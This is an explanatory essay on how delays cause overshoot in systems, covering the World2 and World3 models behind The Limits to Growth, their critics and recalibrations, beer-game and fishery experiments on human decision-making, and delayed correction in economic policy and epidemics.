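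Industry then grows until it needs enormous amounts of raw material. As the mines empty, extraction takes more of the capital, leaving less for investment. Eventually investment falls below depreciation and industry shrinks. Farming and health services shrink with it because they depend on fertiliser, pesticides, laboratories and energy. Population keeps rising for a while because of its age structure and the slow change in family size, then falls as hunger and poor health care raise the death rate. Growth ends well before 2100. *The Limits to Growth* leaves the vertical scales off its graphs and warns that the exact timing has no meaning.

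A supply that would last 250 years at a constant rate of use lasts about 61 years if use grows by 4 per cent a year. Doubling the supply adds only 17 years, which is why more generous assumptions about resources made little difference to the outcome. The team tried several technical improvements, most starting in 1975, and each time growth ended at another limit.

| Assumptions | What ends growth |
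|---|---|
| Standard run | Resource depletion |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, and a quarter of the resource use per unit of output | Pollution |
| The same, and a quarter of the pollution per unit of output | Food shortage |
| The same, and twice the yield from farmland | Pollution |
| Perfect birth control instead of the higher yields | Food shortage, about 20 years later |
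| Both higher yields and perfect birth control | Soil erosion, resource depletion and pollution together |

When farm yields double, for example, industry soon produces four times as much, which cancels the fourfold cut in pollution per unit.

### Acting in 1975 or in 2000

The team next simulated a deliberate end to growth. If births equal deaths from 1975 but industry remains free to grow, income per head rises quickly until the resources run out. Stopping capital growth in 1985 as well prevents the severe overshoot, although resource shortages eventually reduce output. A lasting balance required further changes. In the stabilised run, population stops growing in 1975 and capital in 1990. Each unit of output takes a quarter of the resources it took in 1970 and causes a quarter of the pollution. Machines also last longer, farmers protect the soil, and people spend more of their income on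 services.

Population then settles slightly above its level in the early 1970s. Food per person is more than twice the 1970 average, life expectancy is nearly 70, and average income is about $1,800, three times the world average when the book appeared. Resources still run down, but slowly enough for industry to adapt.

No government could make births equal deaths overnight, so the team replaced that assumption. In the next run, everyone has fully effective birth control from 1975, couples want two children on average, and industrial output per head stays near its 1975 level. Because the population is young, it grows much larger than in the stabilised run. People have less food and fewer goods and services than in that run, but still more than the world average of the early 1970s.

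The team then reran the same policies with a start in 2000. Population and industrial output per head climb much higher, pollution builds up further, and resources are severely depleted despite the savings. During the 25-year delay, the world uses about as much of its resources as it would have used in the 125 years to 2100 if the policies had started in 1975.

These runs separate two effects of delay. When the birth rate responds slowly, the world becomes more crowded and poorer but stays in balance, because the policies have already removed the pressure for growth. Waiting to adopt the policies does more harm, because both reinforcing loops keep running and use up resources that don't come back. Meadows and colleagues concluded that the longer exponential growth continues, the fewer possibilities remain for a stable state.

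### How much of the overshoot comes from delay

In early 1972, a group of Dutch control engineers around Rademaker, at Eindhoven University of Technology, began analyzing World2. Forrester used the word "delay" for gradual adjustments as well as true waits. By the engineers' stricter definition, World2 has no pure delay. It also doesn't divide the population by age. When pollution is low, it adjusts to its sources with a lag of roughly seven months, and the engineers expected to be able to ignore this lag as long as pollution stayed below about ten times its 1970 level. World2 still overshoots and collapses much as World3 does.

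The engineers traced the collapse to the part of the model that links capital and resources, which is almost independent of the rest. Adding or removing a billion people from 1970 onwards hardly changed how that part behaved. World2 allows neither recycling nor substitution, so its resources can only fall, and capital must eventually fall too, however long it rises first. Population and pollution then follow capital. When the engineers held capital constant from 1970, pollution stayed low and population levelled off fairly soon, mainly because the death rate rose. In World3, by contrast, constant capital with a rising population still ends in collapse.

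An economy that depends on a finite resource can grow and then shrink even if it responds at once to how much is left, as a bonfire does to its wood. In a simple model, factories add 7 per cent to the stock of capital each year while the mines are full, and proportionately less as the mines empty. Each year 2.5 per cent of the capital wears out, the same rate as in World2. Extraction is proportional both to capital and to what is left in the mines. Capital then grows until 36 per cent of the resource remains, which is 2.5 divided by 7, and shrinks from then on. In the end the capital is gone and 7.5 per cent of the resource is still in the ground.

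For a resource that never renews, the sustainable rate of use is zero unless people recycle it or find a substitute. An economy that depends on it exceeds that rate from the first day. Quicker information about the mines would help only if somebody used it to cut consumption or develop a substitute.

Pollution in World2 can also grow out of control without a delay. Forrester assumed that beyond a certain level, more pollution slows its natural removal. The engineers' rule of thumb was that pollution gets out of control once capital exceeds 2 plus half the population, with both measured as multiples of their 1970 values. The threshold is therefore 2.5 times the 1970 capital if population stays at its 1970 level, and 3 times if population doubles. This result depends heavily on the curve Forrester chose for natural clean-up.

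The result is different when the limit stays intact. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) presents a deliberately simple model of growth on a finite planet. Growth in the model responds immediately to accumulating waste, and the paper proves that the model always converges to an equilibrium. The proof depends on the immediate response, and delays may destabilise that equilibrium. This case is closest to the reservoir and the shower, where delay alone determines whether the quantity settles.

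Delay therefore accounts for much less of the standard run than the published explanation suggests. Depletion causes most of the fall in industry. The delays keep population rising after industry has begun to fall, which makes the later fall in population worse. A direct test would be to run World3 twice, once as it stands and once with its delays cut almost to zero. On the evidence from World2, industry would probably still collapse in the second run, but population would peak earlier and at a lower level.

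### Adding a controller

Forrester tested policies as fixed changes, such as cutting resource use per head by three quarters starting in 1970. A control policy would instead adjust the action according to how far the system is from its target, as the reservoir keeper does. The Dutch engineers thought this would make corrections more gradual and less dependent on a correct first estimate.

Engineers at Dutch State Mines added this kind of control to a simplified World2 and started the control in 1970, 1980, 1990 or 2000. In one set of runs, the target was the state of the world in the year control began, and population, capital, pollution and resources ended up at very different levels depending on that year. In another set, the target was always the world of 1970. The curves then differed far less, but later starts required harsher action.

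A proportional correction is necessarily stronger the later it starts, because the gap it responds to has had longer to grow. A quantity that grows by 4 per cent a year is 48 per cent above its 1970 level in 1980, 119 per cent above it in 1990 and 224 per cent above it in 2000. The first correction is therefore more than four times as strong in 2000 as in 1980. The other set of runs avoids this harshness by accepting whatever growth has already happened. A real government that acts late can do the same by moving its target to the present level, but it then has to live with that higher level.

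The engineers warned against reading much into these experiments because they hadn't yet found a realistic way to represent the means of correction or to account for their costs. Leaving out costs affects the results. In Forrester's own run with the cut in resource use, the material standard of living soars because the saving costs nothing. The engineers also wrote that any model based on World2 is far easier to control than the real world.

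The lack of pure delay in World2 is probably one reason. A controller that starts in 2000 but gets current data on the state of the world can ease off as its correction works, unlike the reservoir keeper, who has only old readings. The experiments tested only a late start, so they give no evidence about the oscillation that old readings cause.

Adding a controller made the simulated curves smoother and generally less sensitive to errors in the model's numbers. The exceptions were resources and capital, which became sensitive to assumptions about population and pollution because the controller linked them to those variables.

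The Eindhoven group also used a computer to search for the best plan from 1970 to 2100, measuring success mainly by Forrester's index of the quality of life multiplied by the number of people. The best plan put about 5 per cent of world production into birth control at first and roughly a fifth into saving resources until after 2050. It spent nothing extra on pollution until 1995, and then gradually more, up to about 8 per cent of production in 2080. The engineers called these results extremely tentative. The late start on pollution makes sense in World2, where pollution responds to a change in its sources within about a year. If the harm took 20 years to appear, as it may in World3, a good plan would have to start earlier.

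In all these runs, the modellers decided when society would act. In a fuller model, the timing would depend on simulated events such as scarcity or illness, which would change what people wanted and what governments did. Oerlemans, Tellings and de Vries took up this kind of social feedback in *Nature* in 1972. Meadows and colleagues had deliberately left it out. They assumed that attitudes to family size, income and consumption would keep following recent historical patterns, though they acknowledged that people would certainly revise their values once population and income began to fall. They couldn't guess how behaviour would change or how quickly, so they claimed only that each run was valid up to the point where growth ends.

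This omission also limits what World3 can show about governments that respond late. In the run that delays policies until 2000, the policies start on a date the modellers chose and then stay in force. World3 can therefore represent the harm caused by waiting, but it cannot produce a political cycle of restraint and relaxation.

### The critics and the replies

In 1973 the economist William Nordhaus objected that the method amounted to "measurements without data" (quoted in Nebel, Kling and colleagues, *Recalibration of limits to growth*, 2023). Meadows and colleagues had almost no global data on how pollution affects length of life, for example, so they drew several possible curves and tried each in the model. The model's general behaviour stayed the same, and they settled on a curve in which pollution at ten times the 1970 level has almost no effect on lifetimes and pollution at a hundred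 times that level has a great effect.

Their defence was that politicians also act on incomplete information, using mental models that nobody else can inspect. A written model at least exposes its assumptions to criticism. In a passage of *World Dynamics* that Hecox quotes, Forrester had similarly challenged anyone with a better model to present it in the same detail. This is a good argument for writing assumptions down, but doing so doesn't make a guessed curve more accurate. The engineers' rule of thumb for pollution shows that one such curve can determine whether World2 has a pollution crisis.

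Other economists argued that the models underestimated human ingenuity, and that scarcity would raise prices and encourage people to find alternatives. *Models of Doom* (1973), by researchers at the University of Sussex, also criticised the models' treatment of technology. Meadows and colleagues could cite their runs with recycling, pollution control and higher yields, all of which ended in collapse.

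But the improvements in those runs mostly happen once. Growth of 4 per cent a year cancels a fourfold saving in 35 years. If resource use per unit of output instead fell by about 4 per cent every year, total use would stay constant for as long as the improvement lasted. The technology runs can't refute the expectation of continual progress of that kind. A 2005 version of the model added a sector in which technology adapts, which Nebel and colleagues describe as part of the model's most important update. The model can't settle by itself whether real technology improves fast enough.

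A third criticism concerned the model's sensitivity to its parameters. *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) reports that Vermeulen and de Jongh found in 1976 that some parameters had such a strong effect that the modellers must have tuned them to obtain the published results. The paper treats World3 as a model for exploring ideas, but says the modellers presented it as something more scientific and readers then judged it as a prediction.

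Supporters reply that the pattern of behaviour matters more than the exact values. Meadows and colleagues wrote that different numbers might change the date of a collapse or the period of an oscillation, but would seldom turn one pattern into another. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026), which extends a later model of how societies collapse, reports both doubts about the robustness of long-term predictions and supporters' observation that most runs end in collapse whatever the assumptions.

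In Dutch tests of World2, changing the parameters by less than 20 per cent usually didn't alter the general pattern, in which population, capital and pollution peak between 2000 and 2100 and then fall. The heights of the peaks were much less certain. Raising one investment coefficient from 0.05 to 0.06 produced a pollution peak more than six times as high, at nearly 40 times the 1970 level. When researchers at Shell's Amsterdam laboratory merely replaced Forrester's straight-line segments with smooth curves through the same points, population and pollution changed by a factor of two at some dates.

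The engineers also ran World2 backwards from 1900. This run gave a population of 3.7 billion in 1880, more than in 1970, followed by a fall of over two billion in less than twenty years. They presented it as a practical joke and warned against drawing conclusions about the future from it. But it shows that a model can match history from 1900 to 1970 and be badly wrong just outside that period.

The argument from many similar runs has another weakness. The runs share a structure, including a resource stock that can only shrink, so they are bound to agree about some things. Their agreement shows that the conclusion follows from that structure, but it is no evidence that the real world has the same structure. Critics who expect substitution to replace scarce resources dispute that it does.

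### Comparisons with later data

Several researchers have since compared the scenarios with what happened. Turner found in 2008, and again in 2012, that the standard run matched the data best. In 2021, Herrington used the 2005 version of the model and some different measures, and found that two other scenarios fitted most closely, one with twice the resources and one with very extensive use of technology. She also concluded that the world was far from the stabilised run. According to Nebel and colleagues, the technology scenario collapses only towards 2100, although some variables then fall steeply.

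Scenarios with very different futures can fit the past almost equally well. By Nebel and colleagues' measure, the standard scenario has a total error of 0.332 and the scenario with doubled resources 0.347. Both describe decades of growth, and they differ most in what stops it. A good fit during growth is therefore weak evidence about how late the correction will come or how large the fall will be.

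Nebel and colleagues changed the model's parameters to fit the data. They used up to 50 years of data for each of eight series: population, industrial output, food, pollution, resources, services, human welfare and the ecological footprint. For each series, they divided the typical gap between model and data by the average of the data. They then combined the eight results into a total error, giving more weight to the more accurate series. A program tried different values for 35 parameters, kept the set with the lowest total error, and repeated the search from there.

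The total error fell by 18 per cent, from 0.332 to 0.272. The fit improved for five of the eight series, most clearly for industrial output and pollution. It became worse for food, resources and human welfare, and the error for human welfare doubled. The result depended on where the search began, so a better set of values may exist.

The search changed six of the model's delays.

| Delay in World3 | Original value (years) | Recalibrated value (years) |
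|---|---|---|
| From the release of pollution to its effect | 20 | 116 |
| From health services to longer lives | 20 | 38 |
| Until people notice that lives have become longer | 20 | 34 |
| Until family size adjusts to income | 20 | 13 |
| To develop land for cities and industry | 10 | 0.5 |
| Until people notice a food shortage | 2 | 0.6 |

The pollution delay grew almost sixfold, to 116 years in the paper's table and 112 in its text. No global series exists for pollution as a whole, so the paper used the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air and fitted its yearly rate of change. Part of the carbon dioxide that people emit is absorbed and never appears in that concentration, and the paper suggests that this choice of data may have shifted the pollution curve. The program can make simulated pollution rise slowly enough to match the data by setting a very long delay, so the result does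 not show that pollution takes more than a century to do harm.

The change delays the pollution peak by about 50 years, until long after industry has begun to fall, so pollution plays no part in starting the collapse. The paper is inconsistent about the height of the new peak, describing it as lower in two places and higher in another. Resource depletion still causes the collapse, as it did in the 1972 run. Because depletion stopped growth first, the much longer delay in the pollution loop removed the pollution crisis from the period when growth ends rather than making it worse.

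Nebel and colleagues date the collapse in their recalibrated run to between 2024 and 2030, but they warn against relying on the timing of the peak. Industrial output in the run was peaking at about the time they wrote. Growth in the real index of industrial production had slowed, but the index showed no turning point. They also cite falls in human welfare from 2019 and in education from 2021, and a rise in the death rate in 2020. The changes in education and the death rate coincided with the Covid-19 pandemic, a kind of short-term shock that World3 can't represent, so they are poor evidence that the simulated collapse has begun.

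A newer model, Earth4All (2022), includes some of the social response that World3 left out. As Nebel and colleagues describe it, the model divides the world into regions and includes measures of inequality and social tension. In its scenario of late and weak action, *Too Little Too Late*, the main variables do not collapse suddenly, but the effects of climate change grow, social tension rises, and well-being declines over time. In another scenario, *Giant Leap*, major policy changes stop the decline.

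## Experiments in which people manage a delayed system

Researchers have put real people in charge of delayed systems and recorded what they did. World3, by contrast, left out how people would react to trouble, and the reservoir keeper follows the rule given by the equation. In the best-known experiment, most players made the swings worse because they kept correcting before their earlier corrections had taken effect.

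### The beer distribution game

MIT developed a board game, the beer distribution game, to introduce management students to economic dynamics. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987), Sterman used it to study how people handle delay. *Management Science* published the work in 1989.

Four players run a supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week customers order beer from the retailer, who fills the orders from stock and orders more from the wholesaler. The wholesaler orders from the distributor, and the distributor from the factory, which brews the beer. Orders and shipments both take time to arrive, so a player waits at least four weeks for a delivery (three at the factory), and longer if the supplier has run out. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week, a case owed to a customer costs $1 a week, and the team tries to minimize its total cost.

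Every position starts with 12 cases in stock and orders 4 cases a week. In week 5, customer demand rises to 8 cases a week and stays there. Only the retailer sees this, and the players may not discuss the game. They expect to play for 50 weeks, but the leader stops them after about 36 so that nobody plans for the final week.

Sterman drew on 48 games played over four years. He discarded those with serious bookkeeping errors, which left 11 games and 44 players, a mixture of MIT students and business executives. Team costs averaged $2,028. A simple ordering rule that used only the information the players had cost $204 with the best settings he found by simulation. The discarded games had slightly larger swings and higher costs, so the remaining sample somewhat understates both.

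| Average of 11 games | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weekly order (cases) | 8 | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Week of largest order | 5 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 20 |
| Largest backlog (cases) | – | 25 | 46 | 45 | 23 |
| Largest stock (cases) | – | 20 | 41 | 49 | 50 |
| Cost | – | $383 | $635 | $630 | $380 |
| Cost under the simple rule | – | $46 | $50 | $54 | $54 |

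Customers changed their orders once, by 4 cases a week, but by the time the change reached the factory it was a rise of 28 cases. Stocks ran out first, with the worst backlogs in about weeks 20 to 22, and then piled up to a peak in about weeks 26 to 30. A full swing took 21 weeks on average. The results are strong evidence of overshoot, but the game lasted only 36 weeks, little more than one full swing, so they can't show whether the oscillation would have died away.

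### Forgotten orders

Sterman proposed that each player's weekly order followed a rule of this form, and never fell below zero:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × orders on the way)

The gain, α, is the share of any shortage that the player tries to make up each week. The number β is the share of the beer ordered but not yet received that the player takes into account. A player with β = 1 counts all of it. Sterman compares a player with β = 0, who ignores every order until it arrives, to a hungry diner who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes because no food has come yet.

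He estimated α and β for each player. The average β was 0.34, and only five players counted more than two-thirds of the orders on the way. The average α was 0.26. In the simulations the best value of both was 1, so a player who remembers earlier orders can safely try to close the whole gap every week. The Smith predictor helps the reservoir keeper in a similar way because it accounts for the draining already under way.

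The fitted rule explained 71 per cent of the variation in a typical player's orders. When used to reproduce whole games, it explained only 40 per cent of the variation in costs. When Sterman replaced the players with their own fitted rules, costs fell by only about 5 per cent. Most of the tenfold excess therefore comes from the way players ordered on average, and very little from their inconsistency from week to week.

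Two of the factories show the effect of β. The player at the first ordered 65 per cent of any shortage each week and ignored the orders already on the way. The distributor's orders to this factory peaked at 20 cases a week, but the player's own orders rose to 50, and the stock later reached 69 cases. In the reservoir equation, a gain of 0.65 a week and a delay of three weeks give a kT of 1.95, above the stability limit of 1.57. The player at the second factory ordered 35 per cent of any shortage each week and counted all the orders on the way. The distributor's orders to this factory peaked at 50 cases a week, but the player's orders swung less than the distributor's.

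Most players were less extreme than the first one. With the average gain and a four-week wait, kT is about 1.04 even for someone who forgets every order, which in the reservoir produces swings that shrink. But shortages lengthen the wait, and at six weeks kT reaches 1.56. Each player also passed an enlarged swing on to the next. (The comparison is rough, because players act once a week and can't place negative orders.)

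### Measures already under way

The counterpart in governance is adding new measures before earlier ones have taken effect. Suppose a government wants to reduce some harm by 12 units, and each measure takes nine months to work. Every three months, the government adopts measures worth half the reduction it thinks is still needed.

| Reduction adopted in quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
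| Ignoring measures under way | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 21 |
| Counting measures under way | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 11.6 |

The first government ends up with nearly twice the restraint it wanted, although no single decision looked excessive. Unlike a brewery with too much beer, which can wait for customers to drink it, a government with too many rules has to repeal some of them.

Counting every pending measure in full carries a risk that the beer game leaves out, because every order in the game eventually arrives. A law may lose its funding, fail in court or go unenforced, and a government that counts such a law in full will do too little. If the measure from the first quarter in the table never worked, the second government would leave about half the harm in place until it noticed the failure. The right value of β for a regulator is therefore the share of pending measures that will take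 effect.

Sterman doubts that individual managers forget what they have ordered. He argues that in the real economy, many competitors have orders on the way and none of them can see the total. He points out that commercial construction, machine tools and electronic components are unstable markets where delays are long and firms know little about each other's plans. Regulation can have the same problem. A legislature, several agencies, the courts, foreign governments and the firms themselves may all be preparing a response to the same harm, and each may base its response on the harm it still sees.

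### What the players blamed

After each game, Sterman asked the players to draw the pattern of customer demand. Most drew a large wave that rose from 4 cases a week to between 12 and 40, then fell to between 0 and 12. Few guessed that demand had been almost constant, and few suggested that their own decisions had caused the swings. Many thought that better forecasts of demand would have helped, but a player who forgets earlier orders can still order too much even with a perfect forecast.

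Sterman calls these errors "misperceptions of feedback". People overlook delays, forget corrections they have already made that have yet to take effect, and treat the results of their own actions as outside events. A regulator who made the last of these errors might see investment in an industry collapse and conclude that the technology had failed, without considering that last year's rules had caused the collapse.

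The players' misperceptions were partly understandable, because most of them never saw the customers' orders, and the orders they did see really had risen and fallen steeply. Diehl (1989) pointed out in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* that it wasn't clear whether such misperceptions came from missing information, misunderstanding the task, or failing to connect decisions with outcomes.

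Much simpler tasks suggest that missing information is only part of the explanation. Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000) and Cronin and colleagues (2009) found that even educated people can fail to work out how a system with one stock will behave. Suppose 100 unsafe machines enter use each year and 40 are scrapped. If a new rule cuts the inflow to 60, the number in use still grows by 20 a year. Anyone who expects the total to fall as soon as the inflow falls will think the rule has failed, and may demand a second one.

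### Varying the feedback and the delay

Diehl varied the strength and delay of a feedback together to find out which features of a system cause the trouble. His players ran a simulated factory for 30 periods and adjusted production to keep inventory on target. Changing production and missing the target both cost money. Sales were partly random and partly dependent on the player's own production. The effect of production on sales had one of five strengths, including zero, and a delay of zero, two or four periods. Each player faced all 13 distinct combinations in a different random order, and Diehl told the players which strength and delay applied.

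Thirteen MIT students began the experiment, and nine completed all 13 trials. Diehl scored each of their 117 trials by dividing the lowest achievable cost by the player's actual cost, so a perfect trial scored 1. Averaged over the different delays, and adjusted for practice, the scores were:

| Strength of the side effect | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.49 |

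Performance was worse when the side effect was stronger, whether positive or negative, although the statistical evidence for positive side effects was weak. Delay made almost no difference to the average score, which was 0.55 with no delay, 0.55 with a delay of two periods and 0.53 with a delay of four.

This seems to contradict the beer game, but the delay was in a different place. In Diehl's factory, a change in production affected the inventory directly, and only the side effect on sales came late. His players never had to wait for their main correction to arrive, so unlike the beer players, they had no pending orders to forget. Nine players are also too few to reveal a modest effect. Later work on the question includes *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995), and many experiments on delay report that it harms performance.

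In 41 per cent of trials, Diehl's players kept the cost within 50 per cent of the lowest achievable. None of the average costs in the beer game came close to that. In four trials, however, the cost was more than 100 times the lowest achievable. People can evidently manage a system reasonably well most of the time if they know how it works and their main action takes effect promptly.

### A fishery with one owner

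Economists often explain overfishing by the tragedy of the commons. When many boats share a stock of fish, each owner keeps the gain from a bigger catch but shares the loss with everyone else. Firms and countries often make a similar argument in technology policy, saying they can't slow down because their rivals won't.

In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, Moxnes (1998) gave 83 people, mostly from Norway's fisheries sector, sole control of an identical simulated fish stock that nobody had fished before. Although they had no competitors, on average they built 60 per cent too much fleet capacity and reduced the fish to 15 per cent below the best level. They then had to restrict their own fishing severely, much as Norwegian authorities had done with the real fleet.

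The start of the simulation probably misled the participants. An unfished stock is unusually plentiful, so the first boats catch more than later ones can, and by the time catches fall, the owner has already paid for the extra boats. The fishery model in *Thinking in Systems* has the same late and weak signal, but in the experiment people made the investment decisions. The damage was milder than in the model's worst run because the fish population fell below its best level but did not collapse.

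For governance, the result means that an agreement among rivals wouldn't remove every cause of overshoot. A single authority with full control could still let capacity grow too far if it judged the limit by early results. The experiment doesn't show that rivalry is harmless, because Moxnes didn't compare the sole owners with competing owners in this test.

### Stakes, experience and information

Players in the beer game bet $1 for a chance to win about $4, so they face much less pressure than a minister does. Sterman replies that in several earlier experiments larger rewards didn't significantly improve performance, and sometimes made it worse. Diehl's players could expect about $40, and some of their trials were still disastrous. Neither point covers decisions on which someone's career depends. That pressure might make a person more careful, or just more eager to be seen acting.

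Inexperience is a less convincing explanation. Sterman's sample included senior executives, though he doesn't report their results separately. Moxnes provides better evidence against inexperience as the cause, because most of his players came from the industry they were simulating.

The beer game also isolates and hurries its players, conditions a government department can avoid. Sterman had tested the same ordering rule in a one-person game, reported in *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (1989). Each player set capital investment for a simulated economy, with complete information, no other players and no time limit. The rule explained 85 per cent of the variation in their decisions, and these players also produced large cycles from inputs that didn't oscillate.

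Better information about demand doesn't eliminate the problem either. For *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory*, Croson and Donohue (2006) ran a version of the beer game in which every player knew the probability distribution of customer demand. They also removed the usual operational reasons for orders to swing. Orders still became more variable from one stage of the supply chain to the next, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect.

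Evidence from the real economy is more ambiguous. Sterman compared American production of consumer goods, intermediate goods and materials from 1947 to 1987. Materials varied most around their trend, with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, compared with 6.3 per cent for intermediate goods and 6.2 per cent for consumer goods. The last two figures are almost the same, whereas in the game the swings grew at every stage. Ordinary business cycles could also produce some of this pattern, even if people kept track of the orders they had placed.

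Diehl's players improved significantly over their 13 trials, as did people who played the beer game repeatedly in two experiments by Fu and Gonzalez. This is evidence against the stronger claim that people cannot learn to manage such systems. In Paich and Sterman's *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets* (1993), players managed the launch of a new product. Their average performance rose with experience, but strong feedback harmed experienced players as much as new ones.

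Knowing why a delayed system is hard to manage may not be enough to manage it well. Atkins, Wood and Rutgers (2002), in *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making*, compared players who saw their results as graphs with players who saw tables, and recorded the reasons they gave for their decisions. Members of both groups were aware of what made the task complex but still couldn't cope with it. Regulators would probably benefit less from a warning about delay than from a running total of the measures already under way, because keeping track of these is the part of the task that people do worst.

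A laboratory also offers much better conditions for practice than government does. A beer game takes about 90 minutes, and the players can then learn what customers actually ordered, reset the board and try again. A government may wait years to see the effect of one rule, and by then the technology has changed and different people are in charge.

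## Delayed correction in economic policy, epidemics, ozone protection and genetic engineering

The beer game can be replayed with a shorter delay, but a government's late correction cannot, so this section compares four cases instead. They differ in how fast the quantity grew and in whether anyone could undo the damage. Delay clearly let ozone-destroying chemicals build up further, and the first Covid-19 epidemics grow larger, than a prompt response would have. Oscillation is harder to find. The best candidates are Britain's post-war economic policy and some of the epidemic waves of 2020, but both have other possible explanations.

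### Economic policy

Governments and central banks try to keep output and employment near a target by changing taxes, spending and interest rates. A. W. Phillips, an engineer who became an economist, treated this as a control problem in papers published in 1954 and 1957. In his model, production follows demand with a lag. Demand consists of spending from income, the government's correction, and everything else. The correction works like a PID controller that acts on the shortfall in production.

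In *Stabilization Policy Debate, Control Theory and System Dynamics Methodology*, Bueno simulated both versions again, using only proportional and integral correction. If the government does nothing, a one-unit drop in demand eventually lowers production by four units, because people who lose income also spend less. With the single lag of 1954, stronger corrections always worked better. With the three successive lags of 1957, stronger corrections worked worse, and a strength of 8 for both kinds made production swing ever more widely.

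The integral correction causes most of the instability. If the three lags are equal, a purely proportional correction in this model is stable up to a strength of 8.75, however long the lags are. Adding an integral correction of 8 makes it unstable at Bueno's total lag of half a year, because the government is still responding to shortfalls that have already passed.

Phillips concluded that a correction should start to take effect quickly, and that the time it takes to reach full effect matters much less. He thought the worst arrangement was a long wait followed by an abrupt change. This is the difference between a lag and a pure delay in the reservoir. Bueno adds that firms take longer to deliver as the economy nears full capacity, which is also when governments tend to tighten policy. He warns that such simple models can't be applied directly to real economies.

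The delay can also be in tax revenue. In Neamţu, Opriş and Chilărescu's *Hopf bifurcation in a dynamic IS-LM model with time delay*, part of the tax a government collects depends on income at an earlier date. Cycles arise near a critical delay, which is 5.0 time units when 30 per cent of the tax depends on earlier income and 3.9 when 80 per cent does. By the paper's formulas, the cycles exist just above the critical delay in the first case and just below it in the second. The numbers are illustrative, and the model has not been fitted to any country.

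In *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), Milton Friedman divided the delay in economic policy into the time needed to recognise a problem, the time needed to act, and the time before the action has an effect. He suspected that the instruments that are quickest to use are the slowest to work. A central bank can buy or sell securities at once, but the effect on spending may be slow. A public works programme takes a long time to arrange but then creates jobs almost immediately.

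Friedman therefore preferred automatic responses. In a slump, tax receipts fall and unemployment payments rise without anyone having to recognise the slump or decide what to do. He thought even these responses could take effect so late and so irregularly that they amounted to "an additional random disturbance", but admitted that there was no trustworthy evidence on how long the delay between action and effect was.

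In the early 1950s he gave the argument a mathematical form, which *Why Did Milton Friedman Win the Nobel Prize?* (2019) suggests was his most important contribution on the subject. Let D be the standard deviation of income without the policy, G the standard deviation of the policy's effect, and r the correlation between the two. The variance of income with the policy is then

D² + G² + 2rDG

The policy reduces fluctuations only if the correlation r is below −G/(2D). If the policy's effects are as large as the original fluctuations, r must be below −0.5.

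Delay weakens the correlation. Suppose income rises and falls in a regular four-year cycle, and the policy produces an exact but delayed mirror image of that cycle. The table shows the size of the remaining swing as a multiple of the original.

| Delay (months) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy as large as the swing | 0 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| Policy half as large | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 1.12 | 1.32 | 1.50 |

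The larger policy does harm once the delay exceeds eight months, and the smaller one does harm after about ten months. A government that chooses the smaller policy gains a little less if it acts promptly, but it also loses less if it acts late.

*What Do We Know About Long and Variable Lags?* (2015) quotes Friedman's later finding, with Anna Schwartz, that the growth rate of money peaked about 16 months before business activity did, on average over 18 cycles. The lead at individual peaks varied from 6 to 29 months. In the table, 16 months is well into the harmful range.

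However, this figure compares a rate of growth with a level. In any regular cycle, the rate of growth peaks a quarter of a cycle before the level does. If the cycle lasts four years, that alone would account for 12 of the 16 months. John Kareken and Robert Solow made this kind of objection in 1963, and because of it the true delay is quite uncertain.

Franco Modigliani disputed the broader claim in a 1976 address, reprinted in Modigliani and Friedman (1977), *The Monetarist Controversy*. If unsteady monetary policy caused the swings, output should have been steadiest when money grew steadily. He found two periods of steady money growth in the United States after the Korean War, 1953–57 and 1971–74, and output varied more in both than in the years between. In a simulation of 1959 to 1971, replacing the actual policy with constant money growth of 3 per cent a year made the economy about 50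 per cent less stable.

Neither test is conclusive. One covers only two periods, the second of which included an oil crisis. The other is a simulation using an econometric model that Modigliani had helped to build, so its result depends on whether the model is right about how the economy responds to money. Modigliani thought that none of the formal tests of stabilisation policy, including one of his own, was of much value. He put more weight on the mildness of recessions since the 1930s, although Christina Romer argued in 1986 that cruder statistics had exaggerated the instability of the earlier economy.

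Britain provides better evidence for Friedman. In the 1950s and 1960s its governments repeatedly stimulated the economy, ran into a balance-of-payments crisis, and restrained it again, a pattern known as stop-go. J. C. R. Dow, a former Treasury economist, concluded in 1964 that policy between 1945 and 1960 had been positively destabilising. But a fixed exchange rate forced some of the restraint and elections encouraged some of the stimulus, and shorter delays would not have removed either cause.

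When a government delays action for political reasons, it can seem to have been slow to recognize the problem. According to Modigliani, most people knew that the American economy was overheating between 1965 and 1970, and the government failed to act mainly for political reasons. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gives examples of another problem, in which policymakers make the economy less stable because they ignore how people adapt to the policy rule itself. Better statistics and faster decisions wouldn't correct that mistake.

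Some of the swings would occur even without any policy. Bueno cites an estimate that falling investment in inventories accounted for 59 per cent of the drop in American output in the 1990–91 recession, close to the post-war average. Firms that misjudge their supply chains, as players of the beer game did, could cause much of that drop.

### Epidemics

An epidemic grows by itself, like the weed in the reservoir, and people restrain it by avoiding one another. LeBlanc (2018), in *A degenerate Hopf bifurcation in retarded functional differential equations, and applications*, analyses a simple model of this. Let y be the share of people infected, and measure time in infectious periods. Then

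y′(t) = −y(t) + R₀ · h(y(t − τ)) · y(t) · (1 − y(t))

R₀ is the number of people one case would infect if everyone were susceptible and nobody took precautions. The factor h represents precautions, which depend on the share of people infected a time τ earlier. It is 1 when that share is zero and falls as the share rises.

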